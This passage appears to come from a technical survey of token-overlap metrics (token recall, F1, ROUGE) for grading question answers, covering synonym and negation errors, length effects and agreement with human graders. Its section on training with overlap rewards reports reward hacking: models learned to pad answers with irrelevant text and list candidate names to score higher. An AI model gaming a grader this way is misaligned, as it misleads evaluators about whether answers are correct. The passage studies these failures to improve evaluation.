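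However, a low score doesn't prove that an answer reworded the reference. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, had four models answer 11,515 questions from Reddit and compared the answers with summaries of people's replies. The models' average ROUGE-1 F1 scores ranged from 9% to 20%. Their average scores on a measure of similarity in meaning, computed from a language model's internal representations, were all above 99%. The paper concludes that the models kept the meaning and changed the words. But a program that checks whether one text follows from another found no clear logical relation in 86% to 90% of the pairs. Many of the answers probably addressed the right topic but made different points.

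### Repairs and the false matches they add

The usual repairs for missed matches work by accepting more words as equivalent, and some of the words they accept are wrong.

Stemming can join unrelated words. The Porter stemmer, for example, reduces both "universe" and "university" to "univers".

Synonym tables can go wrong when a word has several senses. Suppose a table lists "shot" as a synonym of both "injection" and "gunshot". Under the rule that Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues used, "gunshot" matches "injection" because their synonym lists share an entry. To prevent a different error, the researchers told GPT-4o to include chemical and brand names in its dictionary but not broader drug categories, which could make two different drugs of the same type count as equivalent. But they compared the tables only on correct answers, where more matches always looked like an improvement. A table that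 treated every term as a synonym of every other would have done very well on that test. The rise from 0.47 to 0.53 therefore does not show how many false matches the synonyms would add on wrong answers.

Alias lists do the same job for names. *What's in a Name?* (2021) looks up each reference answer in Freebase, a database of people, places and things, and adds the other names listed there. For Sun Life Stadium in Florida, these include Joe Robbie Stadium, Dolphins Stadium and Land Shark Stadium. An answer counts as correct if it exactly matches any name on the list. But the stadium had these names at different times, so if a question asked for its original name, a later name would be wrongly marked correct.

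An alias list also increases partial credit under token recall. Any answer containing "stadium" scores at least 1/3 against "Sun Life Stadium". Adding the shorter alias "Dolphins Stadium" raises that minimum to 1/2, even if the answer names a stadium in another country.

*CFMatch* (2024) instead uses Wikipedia's links between names, and expands the model's answer as well as the reference. Neither method helps much with numbers or common phrases because, as Kamalloo and colleagues point out, this kind of database is unlikely to contain them.

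An older fix is to write the reference as a regular expression, a pattern that matches several versions of an answer. Kamalloo and colleagues tested this on 444 questions whose references were already regular expressions. The patterns still underestimated accuracy by an average of 9.9 percentage points compared with human graders.

Finally, a benchmark can include several complete references, which helps with paraphrases that no table would list. But a new reference can raise the recall of a wrong answer, so the extra references need testing on wrong answers as well as right ones.

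### False matches

Adding words to an answer cannot lower its token recall, so "Antibiotics do not treat bacterial infections" scores 4/4 against the reference "Antibiotics treat bacterial infections". Leaving out a "not" that is in the reference, as in the ibuprofen example, lowers the number of matched words by at most one.

Hedging can also raise recall, because it adds words. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "It is either Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra" has a recall of 1/1. Token F1 penalises the extra words, but it penalises them in good answers too. The hedge has seven words, and so does "The capital city of Australia is called Canberra" once the grader drops "the", so both get an F1 of 0.25.

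An answer can also contain the correct name without answering the question. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the question is who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. The answer mentions that Ernest Hemingway and F. Scott Fitzgerald were close friends, then names a book by Hemingway. It never states who wrote *Gatsby*, but its recall against "F. Scott Fitzgerald" is 3/3.

The matching words don't need to be in the same sentence. Take the reference "Insulin lowers blood sugar" and the answer "Insulin was discovered in 1921. Donating blood lowers iron levels. Sugar is bad for your teeth." Recall is 4/4, although no sentence in the answer is about blood sugar. ROUGE-L, which takes order into account, still gives a recall of 3/4. Containment gives 0. Such accidental matches are more likely in longer answers.

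Reordering the words in a sentence can reverse its meaning. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) introduced a large collection of sentence pairs to test for this. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" share all six words but describe opposite journeys.

Zhang and colleagues had a program create pairs of sentences with the same words by swapping words or phrases of the same type within real sentences. They then asked people whether the meaning had changed. It had in 67% of the pairs from the question site Quora and 88% of those from Wikipedia. These percentages are much higher than we should expect in ordinary text, because the swaps were deliberate. Among about 1,000 existing pairs of Quora questions with identical words, only 20% differed in meaning.

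When an answer has a wrong value among the right words, it is mainly premise 2 that fails, as in the hypothesis-test example. "Cyclospora is the most likely causal organism" names the wrong parasite but scores 5/7 against the *Cryptosporidium* reference. Premise 4 also fails if the right value appears elsewhere in the answer, as "lower" did in Answer B.

Shortening the reference to "Cryptosporidium parvum" lowers this wrong answer's score to 0/2, but it also lowers the score of Gemini's answer, which was right about the genus, from 6/7 to 1/2. A short reference gives less credit to wrong values, but each missed match reduces the score more.

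Sometimes the wrong value is in the reference itself. ACI-bench is a public collection of conversations between doctors and patients, with a reference note for each. One reference reads "Examination of the left wrist shows tenderness over the distal radius", although the patient had come in with pain in the right arm. A note that changed only "left" to "right" would score 8/9, while one that repeated the mistake would score 9/9. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues, 2026) reports this case. Clinicians checked 40 of the reference notes for the paper and found hallucinations, meaning statements that the conversation didn't support, in 32.

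With short references, word matching seems to accept wrong answers much less often than it rejects correct ones. Wang and colleagues compared word matching with human judgments of answers from five systems to 3,020 questions each. For four of the systems they used containment, which accepts an answer if it includes the whole reference as a string, and for the fifth they used exact match. Word matching rejected an answer that people accepted in 14.7% of cases and accepted one that people rejected in 1.1%. Containment is stricter than requiring a token recall of 1, since an answer that contains the reference string will normally contain all its words. For those four systems, token recall would therefore reject no more correct answers but could accept more wrong ones.

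### Tests with controlled edits

Counts like these mix different kinds of error. To separate them, researchers make one known change to a text and measure its effect on the score. A useful score should hardly move when they replace a word with a synonym, and should fall sharply when they replace a correct number with a wrong one.

ROUGE-1 ignores word order by definition. *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (2026) swapped neighbouring words in summaries and checked whether each metric distinguished the scrambled version from the original. ROUGE-1 had an accuracy of 0.00 because it gave both versions the same score every time.

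In medical reports, harmless changes can lower a word-overlap score more than dangerous ones. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) tested this on reports of spine scans. Paraphrasing lowered BLEU, a word-overlap score made for machine translation, by 14.2%. Reversing a negation lowered it by only 6.6%, exchanging medical terms by 5.5%, and moving a finding to a different part of the spine by 5.3%.

Gupta and colleagues planted eleven kinds of defect, one at a time, in the 40 ACI-bench notes. None of the scores that compared the altered notes with the originals, including ROUGE-1, changed by more than 0.037. This is partly because one bad sentence is a small share of a clinical note. But moving a sentence into the wrong section doesn't change ROUGE-1 at all, however short the note is. LLM judges that looked for one kind of defect at a time found a median of 95% of the planted defects. Real defects were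 harder to find, and the judges caught only 13% of the misplaced text that clinicians had marked.

Mehta, Ojo and Curry (2026), in *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system*, tested token recall itself. They had a small language model edit reference answers in eight ways, including negation, synonyms, reordering and changed numbers. They checked by hand whether 500 selected edits still agreed with the original answers. For each score, they calculated the AUC, the probability that an edit that keeps the meaning will score higher than one that changes it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

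Token recall had an AUC of 0.43, which was worse than chance and the lowest of all the scores tested. Its AUC on reordering was 0.41. Token F1 had an AUC of 0.11 on changes to numbers, so an answer with a wrong number usually outscored an acceptable one.

The paper's results for sentences changed between the active and passive voice are hard to explain. It reports an AUC of 0.18 for recall and 0.81 for precision. When "The committee approved the plan" becomes "The plan was approved by the committee", the passive keeps all three of the reference's words, not counting "the", and adds two. Recall stays at 3/3 and precision falls to 3/5, so we would expect precision to do worse than recall, but the paper found the opposite. It attributes this to the added words, which can't lower recall. The labels for recall and precision may be swapped, in which case the 0.43 isn't a result for token recall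 either.

The result for numbers doesn't have this problem, because F1 stays the same when the reference and the answer are swapped. But 0.11 is one ninth, and the paper also reports exactly two ninths for precision on the same edits. Such simple fractions suggest the comparison used few examples.

Scores that compare meaning can also fail on controlled edits. BERTScore, which compares words through their representations in a language model, ranked near the top overall in the study by Mehta and colleagues, but on negation its recall version had an AUC of only 0.30 and its precision version 0.38. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, had already described this weakness in scores based on language models. They trained a new version of one such score on negated sentences, and it handled negation far better.

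### Which premise fails, and for which references

The studies above don't count errors by type of reference, so the last column of this table is a judgment based on how each error arises.

| Error | Premise that fails | References most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 3 | One or two ordinary words |
| Full paraphrase | 3 | Explanations, and technical terms that are easy to describe |
| Name variant | 3 | People, places, organisations and drugs |
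| Number or date format | 3 | Dates and quantities |
| Inflection | 3 | Actions and processes; almost anything in a heavily inflected language |
| Different level of detail | 1 or 3 | Answers to "when" and "where" questions |
| "Not" added | 4 | Advice and medical findings |
| "Not" left out | 2 | Warnings |
| Swapped roles | 4 | Comparisons, routes, causes and sequences of events |
| Wrong value | 2, and also 4 if the right value appears elsewhere | Full sentences built around one number or name |
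| Name mentioned in passing | 4 | A single name |
| Scattered words | 4 | A few common words |
| Hedging | 4 | One choice from a small set |

Missed and false matches can also cancel out. Suppose the reference is "Cats hunt mice. Cows eat grass" and the answer is "Felines catch rodents. Cows never eat grass." Token recall gives no credit for the first fact, which the answer states in other words, and credits all three words of the second, which the answer denies. Token recall is therefore 3/6 and fact recall is 1/2, so the two scores agree even though token recall is wrong about both facts.

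## How answer length changes the score

The insulin answer in the last section matched every word of its reference by accident, across three unrelated sentences. Longer answers make accidental matches more likely, and token recall doesn't penalize length. Token F1 does, but when the reference is short, the penalty is so large that a correct sentence can score lower than a wrong phrase.

### Why extra words never lower recall

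Let *M′* be an answer's set of words after someone adds text to it. Every word of the original set *M* is still there, so any reference word that the answer matched before, it still matches:

$$M\subseteq M'\ \Rightarrow\ G\cap M\subseteq G\cap M'\ \Rightarrow\ \frac{|G\cap M|}{|G|}\le\frac{|G\cap M'|}{|G|}$$

Adding text to an answer doesn't change the reference, so the denominator of recall stays the same. If the grader counts repeats, the added text cannot reduce *c*<sub>M</sub>(*w*) for any word, so the smaller of *c*<sub>G</sub>(*w*) and *c*<sub>M</sub>(*w*) cannot fall. Weighted recall cannot fall either, as long as no weight is negative. Nor can the best score over several references, because the score against each one cannot fall.

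The proof assumes that adding text leaves the existing words intact. This is nearly always true in English, but a program that splits Chinese into words may split a sentence differently after an addition, and a match can then disappear.

Token-overlap recall doesn't penalize extra words, so a whole dictionary submitted as the answer would get close to full marks on almost any question. For the same reason, deleting a false sentence from an answer can never raise its recall.

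### Matches by chance

A simple model shows how much recall an unrelated answer picks up. Suppose a reference word turns up with probability *p* at each position in the answer. The chance that one position misses it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* positions miss it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. So the chance that the word appears somewhere is

$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

The expected recall is the average of *P* over the reference's words. Take a reference of ten different words, four of them very common function words such as "of" (*p* = 0.03) and six of them content words that each make up one word in a thousand (*p* = 0.001):

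| Length of unrelated answer | Chance of matching a given function word | Chance of matching a given content word | Expected recall, all ten words | Expected recall, content words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 46% | 2% | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 100 words | 95% | 10% | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 500 words | 100% | 39% | 0.64 | 0.39 |

A 500-word answer on an unrelated topic would pass a recall threshold of 0.5. Dropping stop words brings its recall below 0.5 but still above one third.

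The model treats each position as independent, but in real text a word that has appeared once is likely to appear again. 500 words of ordinary prose therefore contain fewer different words than the model predicts, and fewer chance matches. On the other hand, wrong answers are usually related to the question, which makes matches more likely. A wrong answer about insulin will use "insulin" and "blood" far more often than once in a thousand words. If a word has probability *p* = 0.01 at each position, the chance that it appears in a 100-word answer is 63%.

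Krishna and colleagues measured this kind of overlap by comparing human-written answers to ELI5's Reddit questions with randomly picked Wikipedia paragraphs. About 40% of the words in the answers also occurred in the paragraphs. The share was 15% when they counted only nouns, names and numbers that were not in the question. Both percentages are in effect the recall of an unrelated text, with the human answer as the reference.

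### Correct answers with a low F1

F1 has the opposite fault. If an answer of *n* different words includes all *g* words of the reference, then

$$F_1=\frac{2g}{g+n}$$

and no answer of that length can do better. To reach 0.5, the default pass mark in Microsoft's toolkit, an answer can be at most three times as long as the reference. Against the reference "Sweden", any answer of more than three words fails. That is why "Sweden" scores 1.00 and "The country is Sweden" 0.40, although both have a recall of 1.

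Answer length can have a very large effect on average scores. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, from June 2026, tested GPT-4o-mini on the same questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of memory for long conversations, with three answering prompts. Its average F1 was 18.7 with one prompt, 36.1 with another, and 52.9 with a prompt that asked for terse answers. The paper attributes the whole 34-point difference to wordiness. That is plausible, but F1 alone can't rule out that the terse prompt also produced more correct answers.

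Another experiment includes the missing check. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-examination of methods for detecting hallucinations, asked two models the NQ-Open questions, once with only a request for a brief answer and once with five examples of short answers added. It graded the answers with the F1 version of ROUGE-L, counting scores of 0.3 or higher as correct, and with an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini.

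| Model | Prompt | Correct by ROUGE-L | Correct by LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | No examples | 7.8% | 39.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Five examples | 20.9% | 35.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No examples | 24.2% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Five examples | 28.1% | 29.2% |

Both models scored higher on ROUGE-L with the examples but did worse by the judge's count. Most of Llama's decline comes from refusals. It declined to answer 692 of the 3,610 questions with the examples and 139 without them.

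Ross and colleagues found the same problem in August 2026, in their experiment with 171,228 answers. Four models answered questions about invented events after reading up to five documents that supported the answer. According to an LLM judge, Llama 3.1 8B was right 72.6% of the time with one document, 72.1% with five copies of that document, and 87.8% with five documents from different genres. Exact match and F1 gradually fell as the number of documents grew, even when the documents were varied and the judge's figure rose. The answers had become longer, and anyone relying on F1 would have wrongly concluded that extra documents made them worse.

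Token recall tracked the judge's scores. It rose when the documents were varied and otherwise stayed level even as the answers got longer, so chance matches can't have added much to it.

This is a good reason to prefer recall to F1 for short factual answers, but the set-up suited recall. The prompt asked for the shortest correct answer, and the models had to stop after 64 sub-word tokens, or roughly 50 words. An answer of that length has only about a 5% chance of accidentally including a word that occurs once in every thousand. Half of the references had two words or fewer. The instructions also told the judge to accept an answer that named the right item in a short list or added further information. Recall doesn't penalize these additions either, so some of its agreement with the judge came from the instructions.

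### Length as a hallucination detector

A hallucination detector estimates whether a model's answer is wrong without seeing the reference. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers were wrong, and many have used ROUGE-L F1 to decide, counting any answer that scores below 0.3 as a hallucination. The results that follow are therefore evidence about F1, not token recall.

With an F1 cut-off of 0.3, an answer can pass only if it is no longer than about 5.7 times its reference. *The Illusion of Progress* gives the example of a model that was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference is "1813", so F1 is 2/13, or 0.15, and the correct answer counts as a hallucination. In another example, the reference is "24 episodes" and the model answered "23 episodes". F1 is 0.5, so the wrong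 answer counts as correct. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the cut-off, as expected, since an answer that long can pass only if its reference has at least 18 words.

If long answers nearly always count as hallucinations, a detector can score well by measuring length alone. The study tested this by using answer length as a detector and calculating its AUC, the probability that a detector scores a wrong answer higher than a right one. Under the ROUGE-L labels, length had an average AUC of 0.908 on Mistral's answers to three question sets, with no examples in the prompt. None of the six real detectors exceeded 0.817. When the judge's labels replaced ROUGE-L's, length's AUC fell to 0.644, and the best detector, semantic entropy, had 0.712.

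The abstract reports that some detectors dropped by as much as 45.9%. That figure is the fall in AUC from 0.852 to 0.584, divided by the lower value. Measured against the starting value, the drop is 31%, which is still large.

Length predicted even the judge's labels better than chance, because wrong answers tended to be longer. This is a problem for token recall, since the extra length gives wrong answers more chances to match words in the reference.

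The study then repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds length but no information. On NQ-Open, AUC rose from 0.852 with no repetition to 0.935 with one repeat and 0.964 with four. This is probably because, after enough repetition, "correct" means little more than "as short as the reference". Five copies of an answer identical to its reference have an F1 of 2/6, or 0.33, which just passes. If the reference is one word and the answer adds one more, five copies have an F1 of 2/11, or 0.18. Repetition would not change set-based token recall.

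The researchers also had three annotators grade each of 200 answers from Mistral. The annotators agreed with 40% of ROUGE-L's "wrong" verdicts and 74% of the LLM judge's. ROUGE-L and the LLM judge both caught 96% of the answers that the annotators considered wrong.

The researchers built this sample around cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. It must also include some cases where they agreed, because two graders that always disagree could not both catch 96% of the errors. Still, disagreements are heavily over-represented, so the figures help show which grader to trust when the two conflict, but they don't measure ROUGE-L's error rate on ordinary answers.

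The fixed cut-off also seems to cause much of the problem. Without it, ROUGE-L's ranking of answers agreed fairly well with the judge's labels. When the prompt had no examples, its AUC was 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral, better than any of the four other automatic scores compared, including BERTScore.

### When the reference is long too

F1's penalty for length depends on how high the score already is. Suppose someone adds *k* new words to an answer, and *j* of them match the reference. If *m* words matched before, F1 rises when

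$$\frac{2(m+j)}{g+n+k}>\frac{2m}{g+n}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\frac{j}{k}>\frac{m}{g+n}=\frac{F_1}{2}$$

so the addition helps whenever the share of new words that match is greater than half the current F1. Once an answer has matched a one-word reference, *j* can only be 0 and every further word hurts. Against a paragraph, good answers often have an F1 of only about 0.25. Then padding pays if more than one new word in eight matches, and ordinary prose can manage that with function words and a little vocabulary from the topic.

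The same inequality holds for ROUGE-L if *j* is the growth of the longest shared sequence. Krishna and colleagues saw the effect in 2021 when they shortened their own system's ELI5 answers. The first tenth of each answer, 18 tokens on average, had a ROUGE-L of 17.4. Half of each answer scored 23.4, and the full 187 tokens scored 24.4. Repeating the first tenth until it was as long as the full answer raised the score only to 18.2, so length helped mainly by adding new words.

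That is how useless answers came to rival real systems. These are the scores on the benchmark's hidden test questions:

| Text scored, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Word-overlap F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| RAG, a 2020 system | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| Random answer to another question | 17.1 | 15.5 |
| Question copied five times | 14.8 | 16.9 |
| BART + DPR, a 2020 system | 17.9 | 17.4 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 22.9 | 23.2 |

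Both fake answers beat RAG on both scores, and the copied question came within half a point of BART + DPR on ROUGE-L. The researchers' own system led the public leaderboard, and it outscored the longest human answer on the development questions, 24.4 to 21.2. When people compared the two directly, they preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%.

Models from 2020 and 2021 were far weaker than today's, and few of their answers to these questions would pass now. The inequality still applies to any long answer graded against a long reference.

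### Training a model on the score

So far, length has varied by accident, but tuning a system to raise an overlap score pushes its answers toward whatever length scores best. Choosing a prompt is the mildest form of tuning. A developer who picks the LoCoMo prompt with the best F1 will pick the terse one, while a developer who goes by recall has a reason to pick a wordy one.

Reinforcement learning is much stronger. It repeatedly adjusts a model to make high-reward answers more likely, and several recent experiments have used overlap as the reward. *MaskSearch* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer questions with a search tool and tried token recall as one of the rewards. The model learned to make its answers much longer by filling them with irrelevant information, and an LLM judge rated them well below answers from models trained with the other rewards.

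The researchers then subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\text{reward}=\text{recall}-0.2\,\min\!\left(\max\!\left(\log_2\frac{\text{answer length}}{8\times\text{reference length}},\,0\right),\,4\right)$$

The length penalty starts once the answer is eight times as long as the reference. Each doubling after that lowers the score by 0.2, up to a maximum of 0.8. This made the answers much shorter, but the model began to list candidates. If the reference is a two-word name, the model can write 16 words without a penalty, which is enough for eight different names. The maximum also leaves a loophole, because a huge answer that includes the reference somewhere still scores 0.2, while a short wrong answer scores zero.

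In the third version, a large language model compared each answer with the reference and gave a reward of 0 or 1. The model trained with this reward scored 34.71 points higher than the one trained with plain recall and 19.48 points higher than the one trained with recall and the penalty. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the judge used for the final grading came from the same model family as the one that gave the rewards. But the padding and the lists were easy to see in the answers, so the ranking is probably right even if the margins are too big.

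Wu and colleagues still reported their main results in token recall. Their final models were trained on the judge's rewards and had no direct incentive to pad their answers, which makes this less of a problem. But longer answers could still account for some of their best 7-billion-parameter model's 3.3-point lead over a rival in average recall.

*ZeroSearch* (2025), another paper on training models to search, reports that rewarding exact match led models to write very long answers, which were more likely to include the correct one. Under the usual definition, a single extra word makes exact match 0, so this reward probably worked more like containment. The reward was then changed to F1.

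F1 removes the incentive to ramble but not the incentive to hedge. Suppose a model is torn between *k* one-word answers that are equally likely, and it names *j* of them. The right one is on the list with probability *j*/*k*, and F1 is then 2/(1 + *j*), so the expected reward is

$$\frac{j}{k}\cdot\frac{2}{1+j}$$

which grows with *j*. With four candidates, naming one earns 0.25 on average and naming all four earns 0.40. Under recall, the same change takes the average from 0.25 to 1. When there are two candidates that are not equally likely, naming both earns more F1 than naming the favourite whenever the second is more than half as likely as the first.

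The same thing happens when the answer is a list from the start. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes training a model to name the emotions in a video. The reward matched the model's emotion words to those in the reference and ignored synonyms, so an extra synonym did not lower the reward and an extra emotion might match. The model produced longer and longer lists. The researchers then multiplied the reward by a penalty based on the number of emotion words in the output and the reference, trying three versions of different strictness.

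Replacing the overlap score with a learned grader doesn't solve the problem either. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a grader that stayed fixed during training started out accurate but got steadily worse as the model's output changed. Continually updating the grader kept it accurate. LLM judges can also favor longer or shorter answers.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to cap answer length. Some evaluations, including the nugget evaluations that Voorhees describes, have long had a length allowance. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) combines a cap with containment. An answer that includes the whole reference counts as correct if it is at most five times as long as the reference or at most fifteen tokens longer, whichever allows more. Otherwise it needs a token F1 of at least 0.8, which is impossible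 for an answer more than one and a half times as long as the reference.

The token cap stops a model from getting credit by copying out the whole passage, but it doesn't stop lists. With "Sweden" as the reference, the cap is 16 tokens, so a model could name 16 countries and get credit if Sweden is among them. Alves and Vermeersch use a second safeguard, which may matter more. Their model writes a short answer in one field and a detailed answer in another, and the grader scores only the short one. This works well for questions with short answers, but a question with several parts has no short answer to put in the field.

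Caps on long answers are harder to set. A grader that scores only the first 100 words favours answers that begin with the conclusion. Gemini's HIV answer from the last section named the organism only after discussing the case, so a cut before that point would have removed the one fact that counted.

Reporting precision beside recall makes padding visible. In the *Inception* example from AWS, recall is 1.0 and precision is 0.11. But when recall is 1 and each word counts once, precision is |*G*|/|*M*|, the length of the reference divided by the length of the answer, so a useful explanation and an equally long list of wrong guesses get the same precision. The average number of words per answer would convey nearly the same information, and more people would understand it.

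Comparing only answers of similar length removes the advantage of longer answers and can show whether a system's lead comes from length alone. When Krishna and colleagues cut their system's answers to 56 tokens, ROUGE-L was still 22.2 on the development questions, against 18.5 for BART + DPR, so the system's lead did not come entirely from the length of its original 187-token answers. But complete answers tend to be longer than incomplete ones. If one system states three facts where another states two, matching them for length may discard the answers in which the first system did better.

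The last remedy is to subtract the recall that an unrelated answer of the same length would score. In the chance model, a recall of 0.70 is 0.51 above this baseline for a 20-word answer but only 0.06 above it for a 500-word answer. In practice, the grader can estimate the baseline without a model of word frequencies by scoring the same answer against the references for other questions and averaging the results.

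On ELI5's development questions, a random answer to another question scored two thirds of the F1 of the longest human answer. The 8.9-point difference is a fairer measure of what the human answer contributed than its full score. Even this difference overstates the contribution, because an unrelated answer lacks the topic's vocabulary. A wrong answer on the right topic would be a stricter baseline, but someone would have to write one for each question.

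Subtracting the baseline also removes the benefit of random padding. Extra words can raise an answer's recall only by matching reference words it has missed, but the baseline includes their chance of matching any reference word, so the corrected score falls on average. Listing plausible candidates would still raise the score, because each is much more likely to match than a random word.

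## Agreement with human graders on short factual answers

Missed, false and chance matches all give some answers inaccurate token-recall scores. Researchers measure how often this happens by comparing the scores with human grades of the same answers. Most of these tests use short factual answers, such as a name, a place or a date, because people can grade them quickly and seldom disagree.

### Single answers and whole systems

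A score can agree with human graders at two levels. Answer-level agreement means it accepts the same answers they do, while system-level agreement means only that it ranks whole systems in the same order.

System-level agreement is easier to reach because mistakes on single answers can cancel out. Suppose people accept 60 of a system's 100 answers. A score that rejects ten of those 60 and accepts ten of the other 40 would also give the system 60, although it is wrong about 20 answers. Mistakes that all push scores in the same direction can also leave the ranking unchanged, as long as they shift every system's score by about the same number of points.

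A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if one ranking reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Kendall's tau works through every pair of systems. If both rankings agree on the order of *C* pairs and disagree on *D*, then for *n* systems

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Spearman's correlation replaces each score with its position in the ranking and then calculates an ordinary correlation between the positions.

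The simplest measure for single answers is raw agreement, the share of answers on which the score and the people give the same verdict. It requires a pass mark, the level of recall at which an answer counts as correct. It also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of answers that are correct in the first place. Let *b* be the base rate, *h* the hit rate (the share of correct answers that the score accepts) and *a* the false-alarm rate (the share of wrong answers that it accepts). Then

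$$\text{agreement}=b\,h+(1-b)(1-a)$$

A grader that rejects every answer has *h* = *a* = 0, so its agreement is 1 − *b*. If only one answer in ten is correct, this grader agrees with human graders 90% of the time.

### Qaviar

In 2000, Breck, Burger and colleagues at MITRE, a US research organisation, described Qaviar, a program they wrote to test changes to their question-answering system without reading its answers each time (*How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day*). Qaviar drops stop words, stems the rest, calculates token recall against a human-written answer key, and accepts the answer if recall is above a pass mark. For a question about who coined the term El Niño, the key is "Peruvian fishermen". The answer "Fisherman: They called it El Niño" contains one of the two words, so its recall is 1/2.

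They tested Qaviar on answers from TREC-8, a 1999 contest in which 25 groups submitted 41 sets of answers, or runs, to 198 questions. A run could give up to five answers to each question, none longer than 50 bytes in some runs and 250 in others, or roughly 8 and 40 words. Assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already judged all 37,927 answers. These are the results, with a last column calculated from the counts:

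| Recall | Wrong answers | Share of all wrong answers | Correct answers | Share of all correct answers | Share of this band that was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,709 | 92.4% | 336 | 5.8% | 1.1% |
| 0.01 to 0.25 | 325 | 1.0% | 36 | 0.6% | 10.0% |
| 0.26 to 0.50 | 1,399 | 4.4% | 747 | 13.0% | 34.8% |
| 0.51 to 0.75 | 173 | 0.5% | 109 | 1.9% | 38.7% |
| 0.76 to 0.99 | 5 | 0.0% | 61 | 1.1% | 92.4% |
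| 1.00 | 548 | 1.7% | 4,479 | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| Total | 32,159 | 100% | 5,768 | 100% | 15.2% |

More than nine answers in ten scored either 0 or 1, and those scores were usually right. Of the 5,027 answers with full recall, 4,479 were correct. Scores in between were much less informative. An answer that matched half of the key was more likely to be wrong than right.

The same counts show what each pass mark would have done:

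| An answer passes if its recall is | Hit rate | False alarms | Agreement with assessors | Share of accepted answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 94.2% | 7.6% | 92.7% | 68.9% |
| Above 0.25 | 93.6% | 6.6% | 93.4% | 71.7% |
| Above 0.5 | 80.6% | 2.3% | 95.1% | 86.5% |
| 1 | 77.7% | 1.7% | 95.2% | 89.1% |
| No answer passes | 0% | 0% | 84.8% | n/a |

Breck and colleagues report 93% to 95% agreement with human graders, but rejecting every answer would have achieved 85%. (Their text gives 78%, which doesn't fit their own counts.) Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, comes to 0.77 when answers pass with recall above 0.25 and 0.81 when they pass with recall above 0.5. Those are still good results for a program that only compares words.

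Raising the cutoff from "above 0.25" to "above 0.5" increases agreement by less than two points, but it triples the share of correct answers that Qaviar rejects, from 6.4% to 19.4%. These rejections hardly affect overall agreement because correct answers are such a small part of the sample.

Qaviar's ranking of the 41 runs had a Kendall's tau of 0.920 with the official ranking, for which three assessors had judged each question. Rankings based on a single assessor had an average tau of 0.956. The 41 runs form 820 pairs, so if there were no ties, Qaviar put about 33 pairs in the wrong order and a single assessor about 18. The reversed pairs were probably runs of similar quality. This matters because Qaviar is meant to help developers compare today's version of a system with yesterday's, and the two versions are usually similar in quality.

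#### Where Qaviar and the assessors disagreed

Breck and colleagues took a random sample of 990 answers and examined the 72 on which Qaviar and the assessors disagreed. This count includes every answer with a recall of exactly 0.5, whatever the assessor had decided, so it is higher than it would be with a single pass mark. They judged Qaviar clearly wrong in 38 cases, the assessor arguably wrong in 7, and the other 27 too close to call.

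Half of those 38 involved numbers. Word matching gives "1.39 billion" only partial credit against "1.4 billion", and it treats "10%" and "ten percent" as different. Seven involved phrases. "Abraham" and "Lincoln" each score 1/2 against "Abraham Lincoln", but only the surname is a reasonable answer to a question about the sixteenth US president. The other 12 had causes such as stemming and stop words. For example, "IN", the postal code for Indiana, is a valid answer to a contest question about where South Bend is, but a grader that lowercases it and then drops stop words deletes the whole answer.

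Many of the borderline responses mentioned the right answer without quite giving it. One question asks who fired a council representative, and the answer is Bruce Henderson. A system returned a passage about the firing that mentions "Henderson's top assistant". The passage contains one of the two words in the answer key, but the assessor rejected it because it doesn't say who did the firing.

#### The answer key and the length limit

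The answer key was the first of two features of this test that favoured Qaviar. An annotator wrote it after the contest, using reference sources and the contest answers, including those the assessors had accepted, so it could list wordings and alternative answers that the systems had produced. For the question about which company created the Mosaic browser, the key lists the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, its abbreviation, and Netscape Communications. A key written in advance would probably have omitted more correct answers.

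Breck and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it doesn't matter for a team that wants to reuse old judgments while improving its own system. But a new system can give a correct answer that no earlier one gave. They suggest a fairer test using questions from the board game Trivial Pursuit, which already has the answers printed on the backs of the cards.

The second is that answers in this contest were limited to about 40 words, which left little room for chance matches. Breck and colleagues warn that recall alone is justified only when answers are roughly the same length, and that precision becomes important when length varies.

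### Chat-style models

Chat models write longer answers and get more of them right. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* tested token recall under these conditions in 2023. Four models (Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2) each answered 100 questions from three sets: NQ-Open, HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two Wikipedia passages, and TopiOCQA, whose questions are part of a conversation. The models were given search results, and the sample included only questions for which the search had found the right passage.

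Two graduate students marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. They agreed on 92% of the answers, and another grader settled the rest. The graders accepted 961 answers and rejected 239.

| | Exact match | Token F1 | Token recall | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score of correct answers | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
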